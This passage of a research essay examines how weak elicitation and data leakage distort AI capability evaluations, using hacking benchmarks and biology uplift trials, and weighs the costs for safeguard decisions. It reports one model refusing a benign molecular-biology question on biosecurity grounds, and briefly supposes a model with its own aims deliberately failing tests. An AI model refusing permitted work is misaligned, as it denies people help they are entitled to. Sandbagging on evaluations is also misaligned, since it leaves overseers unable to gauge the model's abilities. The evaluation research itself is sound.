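Davidson and colleagues describe several techniques of this kind. Larger versions of GPT-3 could learn a task from solved examples in a prompt, but smaller versions gained little from them. Step-by-step prompting also usually helped larger models more. An analyst who measured the gain from either technique on the largest model and assumed a small model would gain as much would have overestimated the small model's unused ability.

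Lehmann and Vahdati found a similar limit when they had some models play in harnesses that other models had built. Scoring well required both a capable model and a good harness. Sol's harnesses didn't improve the scores of two weaker models, Terra and Luna, so those models were limited by their own play. Even Sol scored close to zero in harnesses built by Claude Sonnet.

The PRO-LONG harness appears to depend less on having the strongest model. Compared with an ordinary coding agent, it added between 15.7 and 21.0 points on ARC-AGI-3 for each of the three leading models that Fox and colleagues tested. On NetHack, a long dungeon game, it raised GPT-5.6's average best score over five attempts from 13.5% to 24.5%, and that of Kimi K3, a weaker model, from 5.1% to 11.3%. Both scores roughly doubled, but GPT-5.6 gained 11 points and Kimi only about 6, so whether the harness helped the stronger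 model more depends on whether one compares points or ratios.

Even so, a technique that improves several recent models by a similar amount won't necessarily improve a much older one by the same amount. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer to allow for later improvements to released models. Estimating its size requires testing new techniques on those models themselves.

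## Models judged unable to hack: CyberSecEval 2 and InterCode-CTF

An overhang becomes a safety problem when the unused ability is dangerous and a developer believes the model lacks it. In 2024, researchers twice reported that language models were poor at hacking, and within months other researchers got far higher scores on the same tests. All the models involved are now obsolete.

### The test behind Meta's verdict

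In April 2024, researchers at Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests for language models. They gave each model short programs that each contained a security flaw and asked for an input that would exploit it. They generated most of the programs at random, so a model couldn't have memorised their answers.

In one group of tests, the flaw was a buffer overflow. The program copies its input into a block of memory without checking that it fits, so an overlong input overwrites adjacent data. A model earned 0.5 for changing a particular piece of that data and 1.0 for changing it to a required value. Most models scored 0, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05.

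CyberSecEval 2 concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states". Models that were better at programming did better on its tests, so the paper suggested that scores might rise as programming ability improved.

The test conditions also kept scores low. The model saw the program's code and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It couldn't run the program or correct a near miss. Bhatt and colleagues queried each model several times but averaged the scores, so one success in several tries earned only partial credit.

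### Splitting Naptime's gain

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran two groups of the tests in a harness called Naptime, which let a model reason at length, read the code, run calculations, and watch how the program responded to an input. An automatic check confirmed any success. Models got up to 20 separate attempts of up to 16 steps each.

Project Zero reported that the top buffer overflow score rose from 0.05 to 1.00. It also tested the original prompt with 20 attempts and Naptime with one, which lets readers estimate how much of the gain came from extra attempts and how much from Naptime.

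| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

In Project Zero's rerun, GPT-4 Turbo started at 0.02. Retries alone added 0.18, Naptime alone added 0.69, and the two together added 0.98, which is 0.11 more than the sum of their separate gains. Splitting that 0.11 equally credits Naptime with about three quarters of the total gain and retries with the rest.

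Even this overstates what the retries contributed. All the successes with the original prompt were partial ones worth 0.5, which a model could get by chance if its input was roughly the right length. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.20 therefore means it got half credit on about 40% of the tests and fully solved none. Glazunov and Brand expected scores with that prompt to level off at around 0.50 after further attempts.

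The weaker models gained much less. With 20 attempts, Naptime raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 0.02. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model in Naptime has to carry out different steps correctly in sequence, and smaller models often fail at one of them.

The low scores also came partly from unclear instructions, which can lower a score even in a good harness. Both Meta's prompt and Naptime's left out that the model had to exploit a flaw. When the researchers added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

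### An easy solution in the memory tests

The second group of tests asked the model to crash a program by corrupting its memory. Project Zero reported a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but those scores came from different models. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76, up from 0.16 in Meta's results, where the best score was 0.24.

Memory corruption doesn't always crash a program, so the original tests could miss a successful answer. Glazunov and Brand added a tool that detects it more reliably. They also found that many of the programs had an unintended, much easier way to crash, and they reran everything with it removed. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores.

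| Conditions | With the easy solution | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same, with better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Same, with 20 attempts | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Part of the gain came from fixing the test's crash detection, which doubled the score before the model had any tools or extra attempts.

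Removing the easy solution cut GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.76 to 0.55, and Gemini 1.5 Pro then had the highest score, 0.58. With 20 attempts, Naptime's advantage over the original prompt shrank from 0.34 to 0.23, so about a third of Naptime's apparent benefit came from the easy solution.

The remaining gain came mostly from combining the harness with retries. On the corrected tests with better crash detection, 20 attempts and Naptime each added 0.06 alone, but together they added 0.29. With only one attempt, Naptime lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.27 to 0.22. An evaluator who tried Naptime once per test would have concluded that the harness hardly mattered.

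Naptime's scores weren't an upper limit either. On the tests that still had the easy solution, allowing 32 steps instead of 16 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 0.60 to 0.76.

### How much of the verdict survived

Meta's researchers had drawn a conclusion about real attacks from scores on small artificial programs. Naptime showed that those scores were far too low, at least for the stronger models. It didn't show that those models could disrupt cybersecurity. Project Zero's Glazunov and Brand doubted that they could, writing that such tools needed substantial progress before they would make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work.

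Their reason was that the tests leave out much of a security researcher's job. Each test program has a flaw, and the model always reaches it in the same way, whereas a researcher working on a large system has to decide where to look and work out what an attacker could control. The claim that models couldn't hack may therefore have been right about real attacks in 2024, but Meta's tests were poor evidence for it because a better harness could change the results so much.

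### InterCode-CTF: from 24 tasks to 81

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a player exploits a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden string, the "flag". InterCode-CTF is a benchmark of 100 such challenges from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. *InterCode* (2023) notes that people and AI agents usually need trial and error to solve CTF challenges.

Google gave its Gemini 1.0 models a command line and tested them on CTF challenges. According to *Gemini* (2023), the more capable versions solved various entry-level challenges, but all the versions struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning.

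In December 2024, the AI safety organization Palisade Research reported much better results on InterCode-CTF. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared Palisade's score with three earlier ones.

| Result | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.0, tested by Google DeepMind | 24 of 81 | 30% |
| GPT-4, tested by the benchmark's developers | 40 of 100 | 40% |
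| EnIGMA, a harness with interactive tools | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Palisade's best agent | 81 of 85 | 95% |

The shares exaggerate some of the differences because Palisade left out 15 tasks, most of which depended on internet resources no longer available. If all 72 of EnIGMA's successes were among the other 85 tasks, its share of those would be 85%, and Palisade's lead would be about 11 points instead of 23.

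The models also differ. Palisade's best agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o to act and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to plan. To separate the model's effect from the harness's, we need Palisade's other runs, which used the same 85 tasks. Palisade's basic harness followed the original InterCode design.

| Model | Harness | Attempts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | Basic | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | Basic | 10 | 53 |
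| GPT-4o | Basic | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 10 | 43 |
| o1-preview | Basic | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | Palisade's | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with o1-preview planning | Palisade's | 5 | 71 |
| GPT-4o, with o1-preview planning | Palisade's | 5 | 81 |

With GPT-4o as the only model, the number of solved tasks rose from 26 to 79. Ten attempts in the basic harness account for 17 of the 53 extra tasks. The other 36 came from the better harness, even though it had only five attempts. Using o1-preview for planning added two more.

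In the basic harness, GPT-4o solved 14 fewer tasks on a single attempt than the older GPT-4. An evaluator who relied on that harness would have concluded that OpenAI's models were getting worse at hacking.

Palisade's harness asked the model to write down its reasoning before each action and to make a plan partway through. The researchers also changed one feature at a time to see how much each contributed:

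- Without a feature that keeps commands and answers in a valid format, the agent solved 8 fewer tasks.
- With 10 turns instead of 30, it solved 4 fewer.
- Removing the planning step, removing the extra software packages and shortening the time limit for commands each cost 3 tasks.

These losses add up to 21 tasks, fewer than the 36 that the harness had added. Palisade didn't test removing some other features, including the written reasoning, which it considered its most important improvement. The features may also overlap, so the agent can partly make up for losing one by using another.

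Palisade's final score is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers spent weeks improving the harness on the same tasks they used for the final test. Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment with ARC-AGI-3 showed that gains on development tasks can shrink on new ones.

The results also don't show how much ability Google had missed in Gemini 1.0. Palisade tested only OpenAI models, and Naptime had helped weaker models much less than stronger ones. Some of the gap between 24 and 81 tasks must come from the difference between the models, but measuring how much would require running Gemini 1.0 in Palisade's harness.

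*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) blurs the distinction further by attributing the original 40% to GPT-4o and comparing it with the 92% that GPT-4o reached in Palisade's harness. The 40% was GPT-4's score, and GPT-4o didn't exist when the benchmark came out. The mistake understates how much the harness mattered, because GPT-4o had solved only 31% of the tasks on one attempt in the basic harness.

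### A leakage check that settled little

Turtayev and colleagues suspected that leaked answers had raised their score. An agent based on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags from other tasks when it got stuck. The researchers therefore told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right.

The researchers called the check inconclusive. The agent had needed only one or two turns for seven of the nine tasks, which could mean that they were easy. The check also couldn't explain other suspicious behavior. On one task, the agent had used a web address from a different task and returned with that task's flag. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this might explain why GPT models started from higher scores than Gemini models.

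Dropping all nine tasks barely changes the result. Palisade's best agent would still solve at least 72 of the remaining 76, or 95%. GPT-4o's single-attempt score in the basic harness would be between 17 and 26 of 76, or at most 34%. So memorised flags of the kind this check detects can't explain most of the gain from Palisade's harness.

Leaked methods could still explain the gain. Players often publish walkthroughs of CTF challenges, and a model might remember how to solve a challenge without remembering its flag. Palisade's check would not detect this, and the model could solve the challenge quickly once it was able to work on it. Both harnesses used the same model, with the same memories, but a better harness may have made it easier for the model to act on them.

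CyberSecEval 2's randomly generated programs largely avoid this problem, so Naptime's buffer overflow result is the better evidence that earlier testing failed to draw out abilities the models already had. Whether a model remembered a method matters less for safety than for measuring reasoning, because an attacker can use a remembered method against real systems with known flaws.

### The "evals gap" and later inability claims

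Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) describes a broader problem, which it calls the "evals gap". The safety tests that exist fall short, in number and quality, of what high-stakes decisions require. Failing to draw out abilities that a model has is one part of this gap. Evaluators have no principled way to measure how hard they have tried to elicit an ability, and no way to establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

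Petrov and Volkov proposed paying outsiders to find better harnesses. At a contest they held in March 2025, four of the seven AI agents each solved 19 of 20 challenges. One team had spent about 500 hours on its harness and another only 17. Palisade's own agent, which used the design from its InterCode-CTF work, solved 14.

In a larger contest a week later, Palisade's version of Claude Code solved only 5 of 62 challenges, after solving 19 of 20 in the earlier contest. About two thirds of the new challenges involved contact with external machines, which Palisade hadn't designed its harness for. The agent built in 500 hours solved 20 of the 62. If Palisade's entries had been the only ones, AI agents would have looked much weaker.

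An attacker can also improve an agent after its developer has finished testing. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) shows this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model that started with a 58% success rate on 36 InterCode-CTF tasks. The researchers raised that rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, using less than $36 of computing and no outside help or stronger model. The best method was to have the model revise its own prompt after each failure.

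This method requires repeated attempts from the same starting point. An attacker with a copy of the target program can make them, but a live system may lock out an intruder after a few failures. The same limitation applies to Naptime's results, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 with 20 attempts but 0.71 with one. Hacking still suits retries in one respect, because an attacker usually knows when an attempt has worked.

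Some later claims of inability rest on broader tests. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) used 50 unpublished challenges and two harnesses, one from the company that wrote the challenges. It concluded that the model it tested could not give attackers a breakthrough. That July, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro remained below Google's danger threshold for hacking, but had improved enough for Google to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

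Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) rates a newer model's cybersecurity risk as "moderate" because its scores were similar to or below those of other open models. The report acknowledges that a fuller test would include fine-tuning the model to bring out harmful behavior. If weak elicitation affected all the models about equally, the comparison could still hold, but the scores wouldn't show how capable any of them was.

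### Network attacks in 2026

By 2026, evaluators were testing whether models could complete an entire attack on a simulated network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analysed such tests from the UK AI Security Institute. Ten models from April 2025 to April 2026 attempted 71 CTF challenges, and five of them also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps.

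The Institute tested all the models under nearly the same conditions, so most of the difference in results between old and new models should come from the models themselves. Newer models solved more of the CTF challenges, succeeded more consistently, and needed fewer tokens. On the network attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped improving early even though it could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, apparently because it wasn't capable enough. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, levelled off at a high score. The version in this study was the first model to complete both of the Institute's simulated networks.

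The token limit mattered too. On the CTF challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with:

g = (y(limit) − y(limit / 2)) / log₁₀ 2

In this formula, y is the percentage of attempts that had succeeded by a given number of tokens, and g is the rate of improvement per tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers counted a model as still improving if g was at least 1, which requires a gain of only 0.3 percentage points from the last doubling of tokens. With 355 attempts per model, two late successes would be enough. The result therefore shows that the tests didn't establish a firm upper limit for any model, but some may have had little left to gain.

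Larger budgets also helped newer models more, so part of their lead came from combining a newer model with a larger budget. A test with a small budget would have missed that part and made progress look slower. What a model can do with a large budget matters more for choosing safeguards than the source of its lead, because an attacker could spend as much.

### RAND's chatbots and agents

RAND, a policy research organization, found a marked change in what people without expertise might be able to do. In its earlier study, leading chatbots from August 2025 made no statistically significant difference to how well people did on hacking challenges. Even participants with technical backgrounds almost never solved the harder challenges in the eight hours they had.

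Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20.

| | Chatbot helping a person | Agent working mostly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Models from August 2025 | Almost no success on the harder challenges | Not tested |
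| Sonnet and Opus 4.6 | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

The model, the harness and the person's role changed at once. Filling in the empty cells could show whether a 2025 model would have succeeded as an agent, or whether Opus 4.6, used as a chatbot, would have helped people just as much.

Both the newer models and the agent harness probably contributed to RAND's result, but we can't tell how much each did, and other tests give only hints. On InterCode-CTF, where the challenges are easy, a better harness tripled the score of GPT-4o, an old model. Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had an agent harness but didn't get far in the Institute's network attack, which suggests that the harness wasn't enough for a much harder task.

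It is also uncertain how far the result applies to novices. The researchers ran Claude Code themselves, using simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They claim a novice could do the same, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. In at least one run, an agent also saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

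The challenges had no defenders who could notice an attack and respond. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding them to future tests, since AI may also be making defenders more effective.

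## What the cases share, and which error costs more

The table compares the seven cases in which researchers disputed or revised the credit for a capability gain, or for the lack of one.

| Case | Source credited | Source the evidence favors | Error in level | Error in slope | Decision affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer open models on MMLU and GSM8K | Better methods and data | Training on the test task (open for GSM8K) | Older models understated | Too steep | Forecasting progress at fixed compute |
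| SWE-bench Verified | Programming ability | Open: ability, leaked fixes and flawed tests | Direction unknown | Direction unknown | Forecasting automated programming |
| Reward training of Qwen2.5 | New mathematical ability | Elicitation and leaked answers, shares open | Untrained model understated by a poor prompt, overstated by leakage | Too steep | Investing in reward training |
| Algorithmic progress | Methods that help equally at every scale | Methods that help more at larger scale | Small at the frontier | Too steep if compute stops growing | Forecasting under a compute limit |
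| Faster progress since 2024 | Reasoning models | Partly reasoning models, the rest open | Small | Too steep or too shallow, depending on how much of the rise was a one-time jump | Timing of preparations |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | The new model | Model and harness together, shares open | Earlier models understated | Too steep | Estimating unused ability |
| Hacking tests of 2024 | Lack of ability | Weak elicitation, at least for stronger models | Understated | Too steep once better tests arrive | Choosing safeguards |

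In four of the cases, the test conditions lowered the earlier scores. Older models couldn't handle MMLU's multiple-choice format, Qwen2.5 did worse with its official chat template, the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 dropped old turns, and Meta's hacking tests gave models no way to run a program. People who treat such scores as accurate measures of ability will expect too little of present models. Once someone tests a newer model under better conditions, they will expect too much of future models.

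Leakage instead inflates the level, but it can also make the slope too steep. Forecasts can still be too low, as some extrapolations from models without reasoning training were.

The clearest corrections came from giving old and new models the same preparation, or from running one model in two harnesses. The source of a gain remains uncertain mainly where researchers lack such a comparison. Heavier reinforcement learning and longer answers arrived together in 2024, for example, and no one has measured how many points leaked fixes added on SWE-bench Verified. We also can't tell from these seven cases how often people credit the wrong source, because someone already had doubts about each one.

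### An illustrative decision about safeguards

How much each error matters depends on the decision. In an invented example, a developer about to test a new model thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a dangerous ability. Safeguards would cost 1 unit, and a model with the ability would do 20 units of harm without them. Safeguards are therefore worthwhile if the chance of the ability is above 1 in 20, or 5%.

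The developer then tests the model, which "passes" if it performs the dangerous task. Bayes' rule gives the new chance that it has the ability:

after a failed test: 0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8(1 − f)]

after a passed test: 0.2d / [0.2d + 0.8f]

- d is the detection rate, the share of capable models that pass.
- f is the false pass rate, the share of incapable models that pass.

| Result | Detection rate | False pass rate | Chance of the ability | Safeguards worthwhile? |
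|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Failed | 90% | 0% | 2.4% | No |
| Failed | 50% | 0% | 11% | Yes |
| Passed | 90% | 5% | 82% | Yes |
| Passed | 90% | 40% | 36% | Yes |

Of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the ability. A test with a 90% detection rate would miss 20 of them, and the 800 incapable models would also fail, so 20 of the 820 failures (2.4%) would come from capable models. If weak elicitation lowered the detection rate to 50%, capable models would account for 100 of 900 failures (11%), which would reverse the decision. A failed test justifies leaving out the safeguards only if the detection rate is at least 79%.

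The harm comes from not knowing that a test is weak. A developer who knows that its test misses half of all capable models will keep the safeguards, but one who believes the same test catches 90% of them will drop the safeguards.

Leakage makes a pass much less informative, but it doesn't change the decision. Even if every incapable model passed, the chance that a model that passed is capable would still be 18%. The developer had good reason to use safeguards before the test, and only a convincing failure could remove that reason.

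This result depends on the starting chance. If it were 2% instead of 20%, the developer would use safeguards only after a pass. If leakage then raised the false pass rate from 5% to 40%, the chance after a pass would fall from 27% to 4%, and the developer would no longer use safeguards even after a pass.

### When someone relies on the ability

Now suppose a software company wants to rely on a model to find security flaws in its own products. The starting chance is again 20% and the detection rate is again 90%, but the company will use the model only if it is more than 95% sure the model has the ability. That threshold makes sense if misplaced reliance does 19 times as much harm as justified reliance does good.

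With a false pass rate of 1%, a pass raises the chance to 96%, and the company can rely on the model. A small amount of leakage that raises the rate to 5% lowers the chance to 82%, which is too low to rely on the model, but a company that doesn't know about the leak will rely on it anyway.

Weak elicitation does less harm here. If the test detected only half of the capable models and false passes stayed at 1%, a model that passed would have a 93% chance of being capable, just short of the threshold. When a capable model fails the test, the company doesn't use it, so it loses a benefit but doesn't have an accident.

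Which error does more harm therefore depends mainly on whether the decision guards against an ability or relies on it. Missed elicitation is usually worse when guarding against an ability, and leakage is usually worse when relying on one. A safety evaluator should take a doubtful hacking score seriously, while a company choosing a security tool should discount the same score until the model succeeds on fresh problems.

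### Why tests give a lower bound

The decision about safeguards depends on the detection rate, which evaluators seldom know. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

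Their argument starts from the premise that completing a task shows a model can do at least that much. When a model fails, it may lack the ability or it may have been tested poorly, and evaluators often can't tell which. More fine-tuning, a better harness or a new way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success. A model that is partly competent at each component of a dangerous task might also learn the missing parts from material in its prompt.

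Success is less conclusive than this suggests, because models sometimes pass by recalling leaked answers or by cheating. Barnett and Thiergart also go too far in saying that failures don't provide strong evidence that an ability is missing. In the invented example, the test detects the ability 90% of the time when it is present, so a failure is strong evidence and lowers the chance that the model has the ability from 20% to 2.4%. The most doubtful part of this inference is the evaluator's reason for believing the 90% figure.

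They do allow an exception for misuse by people. To rule out misuse, evaluators only need to find what attackers could get a model to do, not everything it could possibly do. Evaluators may have advantages over attackers, such as access to fine-tuning or to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose those advantages if attackers steal the model's parameters or the developer publishes them. A well-funded government might also be better at elicitation than the evaluators.

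That exception doesn't apply to a model that pursues its own aims, because it might use abilities that no human tester found. It might also fail a test on purpose. Fine-tuning can counter this if evaluators have examples of the task done well, but they have none for undiscovered kinds of attack.

Barnett and Thiergart thought elicitation might become easier as developers trained models to act as agents, though they called this very uncertain. Results since then are mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between simple and elaborate harnesses had almost disappeared by early 2026, but GPT-6 Astra scored at least 36 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness than in the other.

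### Buffers, checklists and precautionary ratings

Developers can allow for ability that tests miss by using a safety buffer, which means applying safeguards before tests show a dangerous level of ability. Davidson and colleagues cite an early Anthropic rule that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated the danger threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks.

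The 2024 hacking results show when such a rule helps. GPT-4o in a basic harness solved 43 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks with ten attempts at each. That is just over half, so a rule like Anthropic's would probably have flagged the model before anyone built a better harness. On Meta's buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo fully solved none in 20 attempts with the original prompt, but got a perfect score in Naptime. A buffer based on success rates would have missed this, because the model's initial success rate was zero.

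Buffers are also used to cover future models between tests. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only if warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does. The two could instead appear together, for example if a new elicitation method improves both at once.

Davidson and colleagues think developers may need smaller buffers if they monitor how customers use a model and can stop risky uses. A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up that option.

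Better elicitation reduces the need for a buffer in the first place. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has standardised its own elicitation experiments. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that asks researchers to:

- choose a suitable baseline and a specific type of analysis, and run a pilot study
- keep test material out of the data used for elicitation
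- find and fix gross failures, check the model's use of tools, and exhaust promising prompting techniques
- report techniques that failed as well as ones that worked

Several of these steps would have helped in the seven cases. A better baseline would have shown that the chat template was hurting Qwen2.5's performance. A check for gross failures might have caught the unclear instructions that lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score in Naptime.

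AISI also matches its elicitation to the skills and computing resources of different attackers, which answers the narrower question that Barnett and Thiergart think can be answered. But AISI describes elicitation as part science, part craft. An evaluator who completes the whole checklist may still not know the detection rate.

Some developers avoid depending on that number by assuming an ability is present until they can rule it out. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. OpenAI treats a model as having "High" capability, a level that calls for stronger safeguards, before tests have confirmed it.

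In the invented example, this is the right policy for a developer that starts at 20% and doesn't trust its test. A precautionary rating is therefore a decision about safeguards, and forecasters shouldn't count it as a measurement of what the model can do.

### What constant caution costs

If missing a model's ability is so harmful, developers might apply safeguards to every model. The same invented numbers give the total loss from this policy for 1,000 models, counting 1 unit for each model with safeguards and 20 for each capable model without them.

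| Policy | Models with safeguards | Capable models without them | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Use safeguards on every model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Follow a test with 90% detection | 180 | 20 | 580 |
| Follow the same test with 40% false passes | 500 | 20 | 900 |
| Follow a test with 50% detection | 100 | 100 | 2,100 |

Constant caution leads to less than half the loss of trusting the weak test, but nearly twice the loss of following the good one. It makes sense when testers can't elicit abilities well, and becomes wasteful as they get better at it. Leakage adds 320 units to the good test's loss, while weak elicitation adds 1,520.

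The table also assumes that safeguards prevent all harm and impose the same modest burden every time. Both assumptions favor caution. In practice, safeguards can block useful work and still miss the real danger.

*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives a small example of lost benefits. A researcher asked six models how a soap-like plant compound breaks open human cells, a step that makes it easier to find microbes in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and an expert scored two of the open-weight models' answers at 85%.

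We can't tell from one question and one judge how common such refusals are. But if a request is dangerous and open models answer it, a refusal from one company's model gives little protection. The researcher also reports that an Opus model refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. If that is typical, the safeguards targeted the wrong requests as well as hindering useful work.

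Caution can also damage developers' credibility. Customers and regulators learn nothing from a warning that accompanies every new model, and they may ignore a later one that rests on better evidence. Developers can also aim safeguards at the wrong people. A filter designed to stop beginners may do little to stop trained scientists, who know enough to ask narrower questions and spot a wrong answer.

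### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology offers a test of whether developers' precautions went too far. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about problems in their own specialties. No one knew whether that would help a beginner at a laboratory bench.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 of them could use the internet and leading AI models with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The main measure was how many completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

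Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

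These figures can serve as the detection rate in the invented example. Suppose the dangerous ability is doubling a novice's odds, the starting chance that the model has it is again 20%, and 5% of trials of a useless model would give a false positive. A null result then lowers the chance only to about 14%. If the dangerous ability is tripling the odds, a null result lowers the chance to about 7%, which is also above the 5% threshold. This calculation uses only the fact that the result was null. The AI group also did slightly worse than the other group, which is further evidence against a very large effect.

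Other measures suggest some benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and participants with AI got further at 21 of 22 steps. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in one model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose that analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

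The trial tested both the AI and people's skill at using it. Participants had four hours of training with the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped them diagnose a failed experiment. On a written test of virology troubleshooting, Hindustan Times reports scores of 28% for novices using AI and 55 to 61% for the latest models working alone. The novices may have used older models, but the gap suggests that they didn't get all the help the models could provide.

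Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because the models date from mid-2025 and people will get better at using AI. Results on computer-based work also differ greatly from theirs. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), their main result was that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

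One explanation for the contrast is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill, which people can't learn from text. If so, better models wouldn't help novices much. The alternative is that the models gave bad advice, which newer models could fix. The null result, like a capability gain, can therefore be attributed to the wrong cause.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) looked for the answer in participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list, which requires only analysis. The original coding counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

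But many of those people had also requested wrong pieces and went on to use them. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. So a large share of the failures began with a wrong choice before the laboratory work.

Better advice wouldn't necessarily produce a 41% success rate, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. That makes a larger effect in a new trial more likely, but better advice on paper still isn't evidence that novices would succeed in a laboratory.

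The trial made people somewhat less worried, as it should have. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasts. Their median prediction was that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. After they learned the result, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% among the 65 who answered again. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI raised success fivefold, the respondents gave a median estimate of 0.7%.

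Critics of constant caution are partly right about mid-2025 models. High scores on biology questions exaggerated how much the models would help beginners in a laboratory, and that year's safeguards may have prevented little harm of this kind. But developers had to decide on safeguards before the result existed, and even now it is too imprecise to justify removing them from much newer models.

### Preparing early or late

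Forecasts lead to a different kind of decision, because a forecaster can be right that an ability will arrive but wrong about when. A METR post (2026) by a researcher who helped run the biology trial distinguishes the date when a developer should start building safeguards from the date when they must work reliably. Recent safeguards against biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to show the danger will be late.

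Trials are also slow. This one took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and cost $1.9 million. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way.

METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 196.5 days since 2019. Suppose a dangerous ability will arrive after three more doublings and safeguards take 12 months to build.

| Developer's choice | If the fast trend holds (ability in about 9 months) | If the slow trend holds (ability in about 19 months) |
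|---|---|---|
| Trust the fast forecast and start now | Safeguards about 3 months late | Safeguards about 7 months early |
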